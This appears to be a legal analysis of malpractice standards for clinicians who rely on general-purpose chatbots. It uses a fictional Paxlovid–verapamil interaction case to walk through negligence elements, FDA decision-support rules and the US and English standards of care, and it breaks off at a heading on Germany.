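# Malpractice standards when clinicians rely on general-purpose chatbots

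## General chatbots in clinical work and the basics of negligence

Medical malpractice is carelessness by a health professional that injures a patient, and malpractice law determines when the patient can recover money for the injury. Since about 2023, doctors, nurses and pharmacists have been getting advice from general-purpose chatbots. These are AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that their makers offer for any subject and have not designed or tested as medical devices. A clinician can ask one about a patient in seconds, on a phone, without the hospital's knowledge. When the answer is wrong and the patient is harmed, someone has to decide whether the clinician was careless, whether the carelessness caused the harm, and who pays.

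Courts in the United States and in England and Wales approach those questions mainly through the ordinary law of negligence. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, published a legal statement on harms from AI. In a commentary on that statement, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co concludes that established principles will probably decide patients' claims. For the United States, Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, also use ordinary malpractice law to determine what doctors owe their patients.

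### What clinicians ask chatbots, and how often

OpenAI sorts clinicians' common requests to ChatGPT into three groups. The first is advice on a patient's care, such as listing possible diagnoses or checking a drug. The second is writing and documentation, which covers visit notes, referral letters, patient instructions and requests to insurers for prior authorisation. The third is medical research, which covers summaries of studies and guidelines. The company says clinicians' use of ChatGPT more than doubled in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, a news report on the edition that OpenAI opened to verified US clinicians in 2026.

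The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US doctors between 15 January and 2 February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Press reports cite two figures from it, 81 per cent and 72 per cent, which measure different things. The association asked doctors which of 17 listed uses of AI they currently brought into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72 per cent picked at least one, and another 9 per cent were unsure which uses their practice offered. The association adds the two groups and labels the total of 81 per cent "any awareness or use".

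The American Medical Association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, drops that label and says simply that 81 per cent of physicians use AI in their practices. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) gives both figures, but takes the higher one to mean doctors whose organisation uses AI in some capacity. For doctors' own use, 72 per cent is the figure to cite. The headline claim is that use has more than doubled since 2023, but the 2023 figure of 38 per cent contained no "unsure" group, so the fairer comparison is with 72 per cent, which is slightly less than double. Even that comparison is loose, because the association has since added uses to its list.

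Neither figure is specific to chatbots. Doctors most often reported using AI to summarise research and standards of care (39 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2024). *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) lists the other uses: 30 per cent used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28 per cent for billing codes and visit notes, and 17 per cent for help with diagnosis. A doctor could do most of this with a general chatbot or with vendor software designed for hospitals, and the survey question does not separate the two. The published percentages also do not show how many doctors check drug interactions this way. The association is a professional body that sells membership to doctors, and it has a commercial link to the field because its JAMA journals supply their text to OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, under a content agreement.

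Gallup found lower use in a broader group. It surveyed 22,368 employed US adults in late 2025, and 41 per cent of the healthcare workers among them used AI at work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* (2026).

It is harder to find out how many clinicians use AI tools without their employer's approval, since an honest answer may admit to breaking a rule. In December 2025, CITE Research ran an online survey for Wolters Kluwer Health of 518 people in US hospitals and health systems, of whom 256 were providers, meaning people who treat patients, and 262 were administrators. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 17 per cent admitted to having used an unauthorised AI tool at work. Wolters Kluwer's press release on the survey (2026) adds that 40 per cent had come across such a tool in their organisation and that one in ten had used one for direct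 patient care, but it does not make clear whether that is a tenth of all respondents or of those who had used unauthorised tools.

Among respondents who had used unauthorised tools, 45 per cent gave a faster workflow as their primary reason, the most common answer, and 24 per cent said the tools worked better than the approved ones. Curiosity or experiment was the reason for 26 per cent of the providers and 10 per cent of the administrators. Only 14 per cent of providers with under five years' experience had used such a tool, which gives little support to the idea that this is a habit of junior staff. The figures on reasons all rest on small numbers, though, because only about 88 people (17 per cent of 518) had used unauthorised tools. Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey, also has a commercial interest, since it sells UpToDate, a clinical reference work that now has an AI version. Its announcement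 of the survey includes advice from the head of its health division that clinicians should use only "purpose-built" AI systems.

Black Book Market Research's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* comes closest to the subject, because the company asked about ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and similar tools by name. Black Book surveys customers of health technology companies and offers briefings on the results. Of 136 front-line professionals in US health systems, 58 per cent had used a generic AI tool for work in the previous 30 days, and 39 per cent did so at least weekly. They drafted emails, patient letters and educational material, and summarised complex clinical information. Among the users, 17 per cent sometimes or often entered information that identified a patient, and a further 27 per cent answered "rarely, but it might slip". Only 24 per cent reported a clear,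 written and enforced staff policy on such tools.

Black Book calls all of this "shadow AI", which is an overstatement because the 58 per cent includes any employee who uses Copilot with the hospital's permission. The sample is also small. The company gives a margin of error of 6.5 percentage points for all 228 respondents, including leaders, and the same calculation gives about 8 points for the 136.

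These American surveys show that AI is an ordinary part of doctors' work and that hospital staff commonly use general chatbots for text. Only a minority of clinicians seem to rely on unapproved chatbots for decisions about patients, but nobody has measured this well. Doctors want the legal position settled. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI, 31 per cent put clear liability frameworks first, and it also had the best average rank.

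### The Paxlovid case

A patient who takes verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure, catches COVID-19. Their doctor is considering prescribing the antiviral Paxlovid and uses a personal account to ask a general-purpose chatbot whether the patient can take both drugs together. The chatbot reports no interaction. The doctor prescribes Paxlovid, the patient takes both drugs, and an ambulance brings the patient to hospital with dangerously low blood pressure.

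The case, which returns under each of the legal questions that follow, is fictional, but the wrong answer in it is real. For *Appropriateness of ChatGPT as a resource for medication‐related questions*, Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan took questions sent to an academic drug information service, researched the answers in traditional sources, and then put 39 of them to ChatGPT. According to *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a press release from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, one question was about Paxlovid and verapamil, and ChatGPT answered that no interactions had been reported for the combination.

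Paxlovid and verapamil interact because the liver enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down both verapamil and nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid. Paxlovid also contains ritonavir, which blocks CYP3A4 so that enough nirmatrelvir stays in the blood. A patient on a steady dose of verapamil who starts Paxlovid can therefore end up with much more verapamil in the blood than the dose would normally produce. Verapamil relaxes the blood vessels and slows the heart, and too much of it can lower blood pressure sharply, with effects that include fainting and dizziness (Deseret News, 2023). Etkin and Joralemon write that "any prescriber would recognize the danger". A patient's lawyer would want an expert witness to say the same, since it suggests that the doctor should have doubted the answer on sight.

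Becker's Hospital Review's *Most of ChatGPT's answers to drug questions are wrong* reports that only 10 of the 39 answers in the whole study were satisfactory. Among the other 29, 11 did not address the question, 10 were inaccurate and 12 were incomplete, with some answers failing in more than one way. The researchers asked for references every time. Eight answers gave them, and all eight included citations to publications that do not exist.

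Those results are dated, however, because the study ran over 16 months in 2022 and 2023, and the models of 2026 are far stronger. Fierce Healthcare reports that before OpenAI released its clinician edition, the company's physician advisers tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6 per cent of the responses safe and accurate. That is the developer's own figure, for an edition that the doctor in the case did not use, and about one response in 250 was still not rated safe and accurate. One wrong answer about one patient is enough to start a claim, even if the tool's error rate is low. A low error rate may even help the doctor, who can argue that there was good reason to trust the tool.

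### The four elements of a negligence claim

To win a negligence claim against a clinician, a patient must prove four things: the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, the clinician breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the injury is one the law compensates. American lawyers usually call such a case medical malpractice and English lawyers call it clinical negligence, but the basic elements are the same.

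A doctor's duty of care to their own patient is seldom in dispute. It arises from treating the patient, and using a chatbot does not weaken it. NHS Resolution, which handles compensation claims against the National Health Service in England, states in its guidance on AI that all clinicians who use AI for care, diagnosis or treatment owe the patient a duty of care. The doctor cannot pass this duty to the software. AI has no legal personality in English law, as Clyde & Co note, so the patient cannot sue the chatbot, and the doctor remains responsible for applying professional judgment to its output.

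Breach means conduct below the standard of care, the level of skill and care that the law requires in the circumstances. US courts usually compare the doctor with a reasonably prudent physician in the same specialty and situation. English courts apply the Bolam and Bolitho tests, which ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. Under either approach the court judges the doctor's conduct, and the chatbot's mistake is only part of the evidence. A doctor can reasonably rely on a source that turns out to be wrong. Clyde & Co consider this the harder situation for patients, because the defendant will argue that reasonable use of the AI was not a breach, and the patient may have to claim against the developer or supplier instead. In the Paxlovid case, most of the argument over breach will concern what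 the doctor did between reading the answer and signing the prescription.

Causation links the breach to the injury. The patient must show that careful treatment would more likely than not have avoided the harm, a standard English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. The Paxlovid patient must first show that the fall in blood pressure came from the two drugs together and not from another cause, such as dehydration during the infection. The patient must also establish what a careful doctor would have done on learning of the interaction, perhaps choosing another antiviral, or reducing the verapamil and monitoring blood pressure, and that this would have kept the patient out of hospital.

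Finally, damage is the harm the patient suffers, such as pain, the cost of treatment and lost earnings. Here the hospital admission makes it easy to prove. If the patient had taken both drugs and had no ill effects, there would be no negligence claim, however careless the prescription.

A complaint to a licensing board could still go ahead on those milder facts. The board, such as a US state medical board or the General Medical Council in the United Kingdom, decides whether a clinician is fit to practise and on what terms. It exists to protect the public, so it can act on risky conduct that injured nobody. It can restrict, suspend or take away a licence, but a patient who wants compensation must normally sue or settle. A single prescription can lead to both a board complaint and a lawsuit, and the clinician may win only one of them.

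### The record of claims so far

In England, case law has not yet clarified the standard for care that involves AI tools, according to NHS Resolution guidance last updated on 10 September 2026. NHS Resolution describes AI as "still relatively novel from a claims perspective", so it wants NHS organisations to report potential claims over AI early. It thinks patients are far more likely to claim against the NHS organisation that treated them than against the software's developer. It expects difficulties over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to exercise independent judgment, whether the use complied with guidance, training and regulatory approval, and whether anyone disregarded the system's known limitations.

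The American lawsuits that Etkin and Joralemon describe instead target developers, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, over chatbots that members of the public used directly. Etkin and Joralemon were not counting malpractice filings, so their examples do not show how often patients have sued doctors who consulted a chatbot. Such suits would be hard to identify anyway, because they would look like any other claim over a bad prescription.

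Any record of these claims would lag well behind clinicians' use of chatbots. NHS Resolution's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records 15,236 new clinical claims in the year to March 2026, up from 14,428 the year before, and warns that claims may take many years to arrive and represent only a fraction of incidents. NHS Resolution kept 84 per cent of claims out of formal processes that year, so most ended without a judgment that other courts could follow. In the United States, doctors' use of AI to summarise research tripled between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, so many of the injuries to which it may have contributed, if there are any, are too recent for a trial.

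In some claims, the clinician's use of a chatbot may never be discovered. A conversation on a personal account does not appear in the patient's notes unless the clinician records it there. Clyde & Co advise clinicians to document why they used the tool, what they typed, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. The doctor in the Paxlovid case may have recorded none of this. If so, a lawyer who had only the hospital's file would see that the doctor prescribed Paxlovid to a patient already on verapamil, but would have no reason to ask about ChatGPT.

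## Identify the tool and what approval it had

If the patient's lawyer learns that the doctor asked a chatbot, the lawyer next needs to establish which product it was, whose account it ran on and the date. The patient's side will probably call the tool "unapproved", which may mean that no regulator authorised it, the hospital had not approved it, or the developer's terms ruled out the use. A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. When Wolters Kluwer asked hospital staff about "unauthorised" tools, for example, the question concerned the employer's permission, not medical device law.

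### Four tools the doctor might have used

The doctor in the Paxlovid case used a personal consumer account. If the chatbot was ChatGPT and the doctor was in the United States, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) applied. They prohibit using output "relating to a person" for a purpose that could materially affect that person, such as making medical decisions. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes another OpenAI rule, which bars tailored medical advice given without a licensed professional's involvement. However, a doctor who asks the chatbot a question is a licensed professional.

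Whether the doctor broke the consumer terms may therefore depend on what the doctor typed. An answer about whether Paxlovid interacts with verapamil doesn't relate to a particular person, but an answer about what to prescribe clearly does if the doctor pasted in the patient's age, history and drug list.

In April 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, an edition free to US doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists who verify their licence. The product's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, describes a tool for clinical work "at the time of care". It searches medical sources and cites them, and its suggested uses include reviewing care pathways, drafting referral letters and "reasoning through differentials" (weighing possible diagnoses). OpenAI adds that clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information as appropriate. Clinicians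 can sign up individually even if their hospital has its own contract with OpenAI, so having an account doesn't show that their employer approved the tool.

The hospital-wide product is ChatGPT for Healthcare. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, administrators can turn on the medical search for all staff or only for chosen groups. They can also connect the chatbot to patient charts in Epic, a widely used electronic record system. Individual clinician accounts do not allow this connection. With it, the chatbot could have found the verapamil in the chart. A hospital contract is good evidence of employer approval, but someone still has to check whether the approval covered this doctor and this task. Other developers sell similar products, such as Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, which Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* describes.

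An authorised medical device may also run on a language model. The law firm McGuireWoods gives the example of UpDoc, whose platform lets clinicians deploy AI agents for certain care tasks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the platform in December 2025, and UpDoc describes it as the first cleared software to use patient-facing large language models. The clearance covers the use the maker submitted to the FDA, so it would not help a doctor who used the device for something else.

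| Tool | Regulator authorisation | Employer approval | Developer's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | None | Only if the hospital separately allows it | Not for diagnosis or treatment; no medical decisions from output relating to a person |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | None announced | Not implied by the account | Clinical support invited, but the general clause on diagnosis and treatment has no exception for it |
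| ChatGPT for Healthcare | None announced | Yes, though perhaps not for every task or group | Independent judgment required; no analysis of medical images or signals |
| Authorised device | Yes, for the stated use | Still needed | Depends on the product and its labelling |

### When US law treats decision support as a device

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some of it out of the legal definition of a medical device. The exemption applies to a software function only if it meets four criteria, all of which turn on what the software is for. The maker:

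1. does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiogram;
2. intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as studies and guidelines;
3. intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
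4. intends the professional to be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that binds neither the agency nor the public, explains how the agency reads these criteria. One of its examples of exempt software is close to the Paxlovid case. In that example, a professional enters several drug names and the program returns the known interactions. The example assumes that the program also meets criterion 4. The FDA thinks software that gives interaction alerts should link directly to a trusted, current source, such as the drug labels on the government's DailyMed site. More generally, it recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software and what data they relied on, and that the output flag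 missing patient information.

A chatbot that answers "no interaction" and gives no source falls well short of this. Citations in a clinician edition would help because the doctor could open the source, but they would not explain how the model got from the source to the answer. The law firm McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises makers of products based on large language models to consider whether their training data are accessible enough to make a clinician's review possible. The FDA accepts other ways of meeting the criterion, so a product can still meet it without a description of its training data.

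### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published an earlier version of the guidance in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026, then reissued the new guidance on 29 January. Citations should use the 29 January version.

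The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA treated a list of options as support for the clinician's judgment and a single answer as a device function. It still considers that a specific output or directive fails criterion 3, but it now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software might recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

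This policy is narrower than an exemption. *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the FDA's examples as software that "could satisfy Criterion 3". However, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras's (2026) slides for an FDA webinar, labels the same examples as meeting every criterion except criterion 3. The software therefore remains an unauthorised device that the agency has chosen to leave alone, and a patient's lawyer could accurately call it that. Arnold & Porter also notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

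The FDA also now excludes time-critical software under criterion 4 rather than criterion 3, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The single-recommendation policy can therefore cover software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or similar event, but not software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours. The reissued guidance links the exclusion to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, which the FDA says grows when action is urgent. Arnold & Porter reported on 21 January that the FDA had removed its discussion of automation bias, but that report was about the first text, not the reissued guidance.

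General chatbots are hard to classify under these rules because their output depends on the question. If a doctor asks for the options for a patient with COVID-19 who takes verapamil, a chatbot may produce a list, which criterion 3 allows. If the doctor asks what to prescribe, the same chatbot may answer "Paxlovid". The single-recommendation policy would not cover that answer, because the doctor had other reasonable choices, such as a different antiviral. The time limit matters less here because patients should start Paxlovid within five days of their first symptoms, which leaves a doctor ample time to look up an interaction.

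### Intended use, and how marketing strains it

A consumer chatbot stays outside device law because US law defines a device by its intended use, and OpenAI disclaims any medical use. The four criteria would not exempt it, since they cover only software meant for health professionals. The FDA treats software that supports or provides recommendations to patients as a device, although it does not enforce the rules against every such product.

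Under the regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a maker's intent is judged objectively, so a disclaimer does not settle it. Evidence of intent can include labelling, advertising, company statements and the company's knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose it does not advertise. The provision that such knowledge is not enough alone applies only to devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and a general chatbot is in neither group.

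OpenAI's advertising to hospitals is hard to reconcile with its disclaimer. When it launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI (2026) told hospitals that cited evidence helps clinicians reason through cases "so patients get to the right diagnosis and treatment sooner". The announcement included a picture of the product listing possible diagnoses, with likelihoods, for a patient with cognitive decline after a stroke. On its sales page, OpenAI promises to "help clinicians make better decisions, faster". But the service terms in force in November 2026 apply the clause about diagnosis and treatment to "our Services", with no exception for the healthcare products.

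OpenAI can reasonably reply that Congress exempted software that helps a clinician to reason. Its terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare seem to have been written with that exemption in mind. They bar users from relying "primarily or solely" on the output, which follows criterion 4, and from using the product to analyse medical images or signals, which follows criterion 1. This argument is much better than the bare disclaimer, but it depends on whether clinicians can review the basis for an answer, and those terms have no equivalent clause for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

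The FDA has not resolved the question. DiAngelo (2024) reported in *What does the advent of generative AI mean for the FDA's legal framework?* that in October 2024 the agency was already concerned that a framework built on intended use might not suit generative AI. When its advisory committee discussed AI devices for mental health in November 2025, the chair limited the meeting to products with a medical purpose, excluding broadly available tools (FDA, 2025). The agency invited public comment on generative AI devices in August 2026, and the risks under discussion include uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

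### The position in the United Kingdom

UK device law also starts from the manufacturer's purpose. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The labelling, instructions and promotional material are the evidence of that intention. A consumer chatbot sold for general use is therefore probably not a device in either country. But the UK has no equivalent of the four American criteria, so a manufacturer that promoted a chatbot to British doctors for working through diagnoses could not avoid regulation just by showing that the doctors could check its reasoning.

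ChatGPT for Clinicians was open only to US clinicians at launch, so an English doctor who says "I used ChatGPT" more likely means a consumer account or a product their employer bought.

### What regulatory status proves

Device law mostly regulates those who make and sell devices. A doctor who types a question into an unauthorised chatbot does not usually break that law, so the patient cannot treat the lack of authorisation as a breach of the duty of care in itself. The court still has to decide whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, and the tool's authorisation status is one piece of evidence. Arnold & Porter expect liability for malfunctions and misread results to remain a key issue whether or not the FDA reviews a product.

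A doctor who used an authorised tool for its stated purpose can argue in their defence that a regulator had examined it for that use. That does not excuse acting on an answer that any competent prescriber would have doubted. If the chatbot was not authorised, the patient can argue that no independent body had checked whether it was safe to use for drug interactions. The doctor can reply that careful doctors also rely on textbooks and colleagues' advice, which nobody authorises.

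Using exempt software is harder for a doctor to defend than it may seem. The exemption rests on the assumption that the professional can check the advice and will not rely primarily on it, and does not mean that the FDA found the software accurate. A patient's lawyer can point out that the doctor relied primarily on the advice without checking it. A jury can consider that argument, but it is not a legal rule, because the exemption criteria describe what software makers must intend and do not set the standard of care for doctors.

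The developer's terms carry less weight. They are a contract between the doctor and OpenAI, and the patient is not a party to it. In a negligence case, they are mainly useful for showing that the doctor had been warned.

### Why off-label prescribing is only a partial comparison

Doctors will often compare using an unauthorised chatbot with off-label prescribing, the use of a drug or device for a purpose its regulator has not approved. Off-label prescribing is lawful and common. *FDA Clarifies Its Evaluations for Intended Use* (FDAnews, 2020) reports that the FDA generally does not seek to interfere when clinicians use their professional judgment to prescribe this way for individual patients. An off-label prescription can still be negligent, but the comparison is sound to the extent that, in both cases, a lack of regulatory approval does not by itself show that the clinician was careless.

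The comparison with off-label prescribing fails as a reason to trust the chatbot. A drug prescribed off-label has passed regulatory review for at least one purpose, so the doctor knows the product, its dose range and its recorded side effects. No regulator has reviewed a consumer chatbot for any medical purpose. The drug also stays the same from week to week, whereas generative AI can give different answers to similar questions and the developer can replace the model at any time. Studies of last year's version may therefore be of little use in judging this year's. The federal regulation makes a similar distinction, protecting companies that merely know about unapproved uses of a device only if the device is already authorised or exempt.

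The Paxlovid prescription itself could have been on-label. The doctor used a source of information without authorisation, and a closer comparison than off-label prescribing would be consulting an anonymous reference book with no edition date. A doctor may consult such a book, but would be expected to check it before prescribing.

### Classifying the tool in the Paxlovid case

On the facts given, the doctor used a general-purpose chatbot through a consumer account. No regulator had authorised it for checking drug interactions, and no authorisation was needed if its maker really did not intend a medical use. Nothing suggests that the employer had approved it. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI had disclaimed its use for diagnosis and treatment, and the doctor may have broken the consumer terms, depending on how much patient information the question included. None of this proves carelessness, but it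 leaves the doctor with little besides the answer itself to justify relying on it.

Suppose instead that the doctor was in the United States and used ChatGPT for Clinicians. The tool would still have no regulator authorisation, but the doctor could argue that it was exempt decision support, since the FDA gives looking up drug interactions as an example. The developer had also invited clinical questions, which makes asking this one easier to defend. The doctor would still lack employer approval, having signed up alone. If the answer came with citations, the patient's lawyer would ask whether the doctor had opened them.

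## Find the standard of care the clinician is held to

How careful the doctor in the Paxlovid case had to be depends on where the treatment took place. Courts mostly rely on other doctors to establish this, but in different ways. In some US states the expert witness describes what doctors usually do, and in others what a reasonable doctor would have done. English judges apply the Bolam and Bolitho tests, and a German court appoints its own expert to advise on the standard.

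### Custom and reasonable care in the United States

In ordinary negligence cases, custom is only evidence of reasonable care. A business that did what all its competitors did can still lose because, as Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1932, "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. During the twentieth century, American courts gave doctors a privilege that other trades lacked, and did not find them negligent if they had followed customary practice. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives two reasons for the privilege. Judges doubted that jurors could sensibly condemn a treatment that most doctors gave, and they trusted doctors to put patients before profit.

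Some state courts still apply this rule. The Nebraska Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that the standard lies in "the customary practices prevailing among reasonable and prudent physicians". The Wisconsin Supreme Court went further in 2017, affirming a decision that customary care needs no scientific proof that it works. Other states ask what a reasonable physician would have done, whether or not most physicians do it. Wyoming's Supreme Court said in 1981 that doctors cannot excuse negligence merely by showing that others "practice the same kind of negligence".

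Nobody has an exact count of the states on each side. According to Peters, by 2000, 12 jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had endorsed a reasonable physician standard, together about 40 per cent. Model jury instructions have shifted toward reasonable care faster than appeal court rulings have. Peters cites a 2023 memorandum in which Larry Stewart, an adviser to the American Law Institute, found reasonable-care or similar wording in most states' instructions. In *A Bridge Too Far*, Stewart and Peck (2025) now report such wording in every US jurisdiction. That seems overstated. Their list includes New Jersey, whose instruction, quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), refers to the knowledge and skill that the "average physician" normally has and uses. That wording is closer to custom because it describes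 what doctors typically do.

The two standards differ less in court than in theory. In custom states, judges often let an expert testify that care was "acceptable" or "appropriate" without evidence of how common it was. Experts rarely know what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and one physician-lawyer whom Peters cites thinks proving a custom would take a national survey.

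Under either standard, the patient's expert in the Paxlovid case would testify in much the same way about the prescription, saying that doctors ordinarily deal with the interaction before giving Paxlovid to someone on verapamil and that a reasonable doctor would do so. The standards could produce different results if the doctor proved that colleagues ordinarily check interactions with a chatbot and nothing else. That proof could win the case in a strict custom state, but a jury in a reasonable-care state could believe it and still find the doctor careless.

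### The 2024 restatement and its weight in court

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, law professors and practising lawyers. Its restatements summarise judge-made law and, in part, recommend what it should be. In May 2024 the institute approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5 defines reasonable medical care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances.

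Under this definition, the expert describes what doctors consider competent, which may be better than what they usually do. According to the official comments, it should be no defense that many other providers give "similarly deficient care". Custom still matters, because the comments describe prevailing practice as usually competent and often a useful benchmark. An early draft presumed that custom set the standard. According to Peters, the patients' side objected, and the drafters removed that language in January 2024.

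The drafters also avoided the phrase "reasonable physician". Peters, who advised them, thinks they feared that jurors would use it to invent medical standards. He considers the fear unnecessary because the patient would still need an expert. He also points out that doctors win about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers think the patient should win.

Section 5 lists circumstances that bear on the standard, and several count against the Paxlovid doctor. One is the patient's medical condition, which here included treatment with verapamil. Another is the state of medical knowledge at the time, and the interaction was already well known. A third is the resources available to the provider. This would matter to a doctor in a remote clinic with no pharmacist or reference works, but a doctor with access to a chatbot could also check the government's free drug labels. Because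 the standard compares providers with "similar" ones, a pharmacist who relied on the same answer would have to meet the standard of other pharmacists, who specialise in spotting interactions.

The restatement isn't binding, so a state's judges can adopt section 5, borrow from it or ignore it, and a state statute overrides it. Hall, one of the drafters, describes restatements in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* as syntheses of existing doctrine with very limited power to force change. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, no known reported opinion had examined this restatement as of March 2025.

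The US Supreme Court has since cited it in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, but that was a free speech case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. According to the American Law Institute's *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (2026), the majority cited section 11, on patients who agree to non-standard care, and only Justice Jackson's dissent quoted section 5. Neither opinion changes the malpractice standard in any state. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) warn doctors that many courts will still rely significantly on prevailing practice for now. A lawyer with the Paxlovid case should therefore start with the state's own decisions and jury instructions, and use section 5 to argue any questions those leave open.

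### The Bolam and Bolitho tests

The English test of a responsible body of professional opinion comes from Mr Justice McNair's jury direction in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). The responsible body can be a minority, so a defendant does not have to show that the practice is usual. Many US states protect doctors similarly through the "respectable minority" or "two schools of thought" doctrine.

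Critics thought that *Bolam* let the profession judge itself, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, partly answered them in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* in 1997. Browne-Wilkinson recounts in *Bolitho* that Patrick Bolitho was two when respiratory failure led to a cardiac arrest and catastrophic brain damage at St Bartholomew's Hospital in January 1984. A doctor had failed to come when a nurse called. The defence was that the doctor would not have put a breathing tube into the boy's airway even if she had come, and the experts disagreed over whether leaving him without one would have been acceptable.

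Lord Browne-Wilkinson's judgment added the requirement of logical analysis. In the passage quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, he explains that a doctor can be liable despite professional support if the judge is not satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible". The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject an expert's view only rarely. He did not do so in that case, and the family lost. A 1998 comment on the decision is titled *The Bolam Test Lives On*.

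If the Paxlovid doctor worked in England, the defence would need an expert to say that a responsible body of doctors would have prescribed as this doctor did. The expert could honestly say that responsible doctors consult chatbots, and that some would prescribe Paxlovid to a patient on verapamil, with precautions. Neither statement supports prescribing it without precautions because a chatbot reported no interaction, as this doctor did. Even if an expert supported that too, the judge would ask how the expert had weighed the minute it takes to check a second source against the risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and it is hard to think of a good answer.

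### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. The taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) lists the six barristers who wrote the statement: Matthew Lavy KC, Jacob Turner, Iain Munro, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick and Isabel Barter. They consulted eight outside experts and covered only unintentional harm, according to the taskforce's page, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*.

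No court has to follow the statement, which is not a judgment or an Act of Parliament. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes the taskforce's warning not to rely on it for any particular circumstances, but the firm expects it to be highly influential with judges. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, reports that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. He also calls the new statement authoritative, but he is not an outsider, as he was one of the eight experts.

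The authors keep the ordinary test of reasonable care and skill for professionals. Its requirements are "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", a phrase Clyde & Co quote. The court will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional doing that task should have done, and will also consider any regulatory guidelines. Clyde & Co conclude that *Bolam* remains central.

This wording helps exclude general arguments about whether doctors should use AI. In the Paxlovid case, the profession is medicine and the task is checking whether two drugs are safe together. The situation is that the patient had a few days to start treatment, so the doctor had time to check. The same doctor might meet the standard if they used the same chatbot to shorten a referral letter and read the result before sending it. A doctor who had to choose a drug within seconds, with no other source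 available, would also have a better case.

### Germany's court-appointed experts

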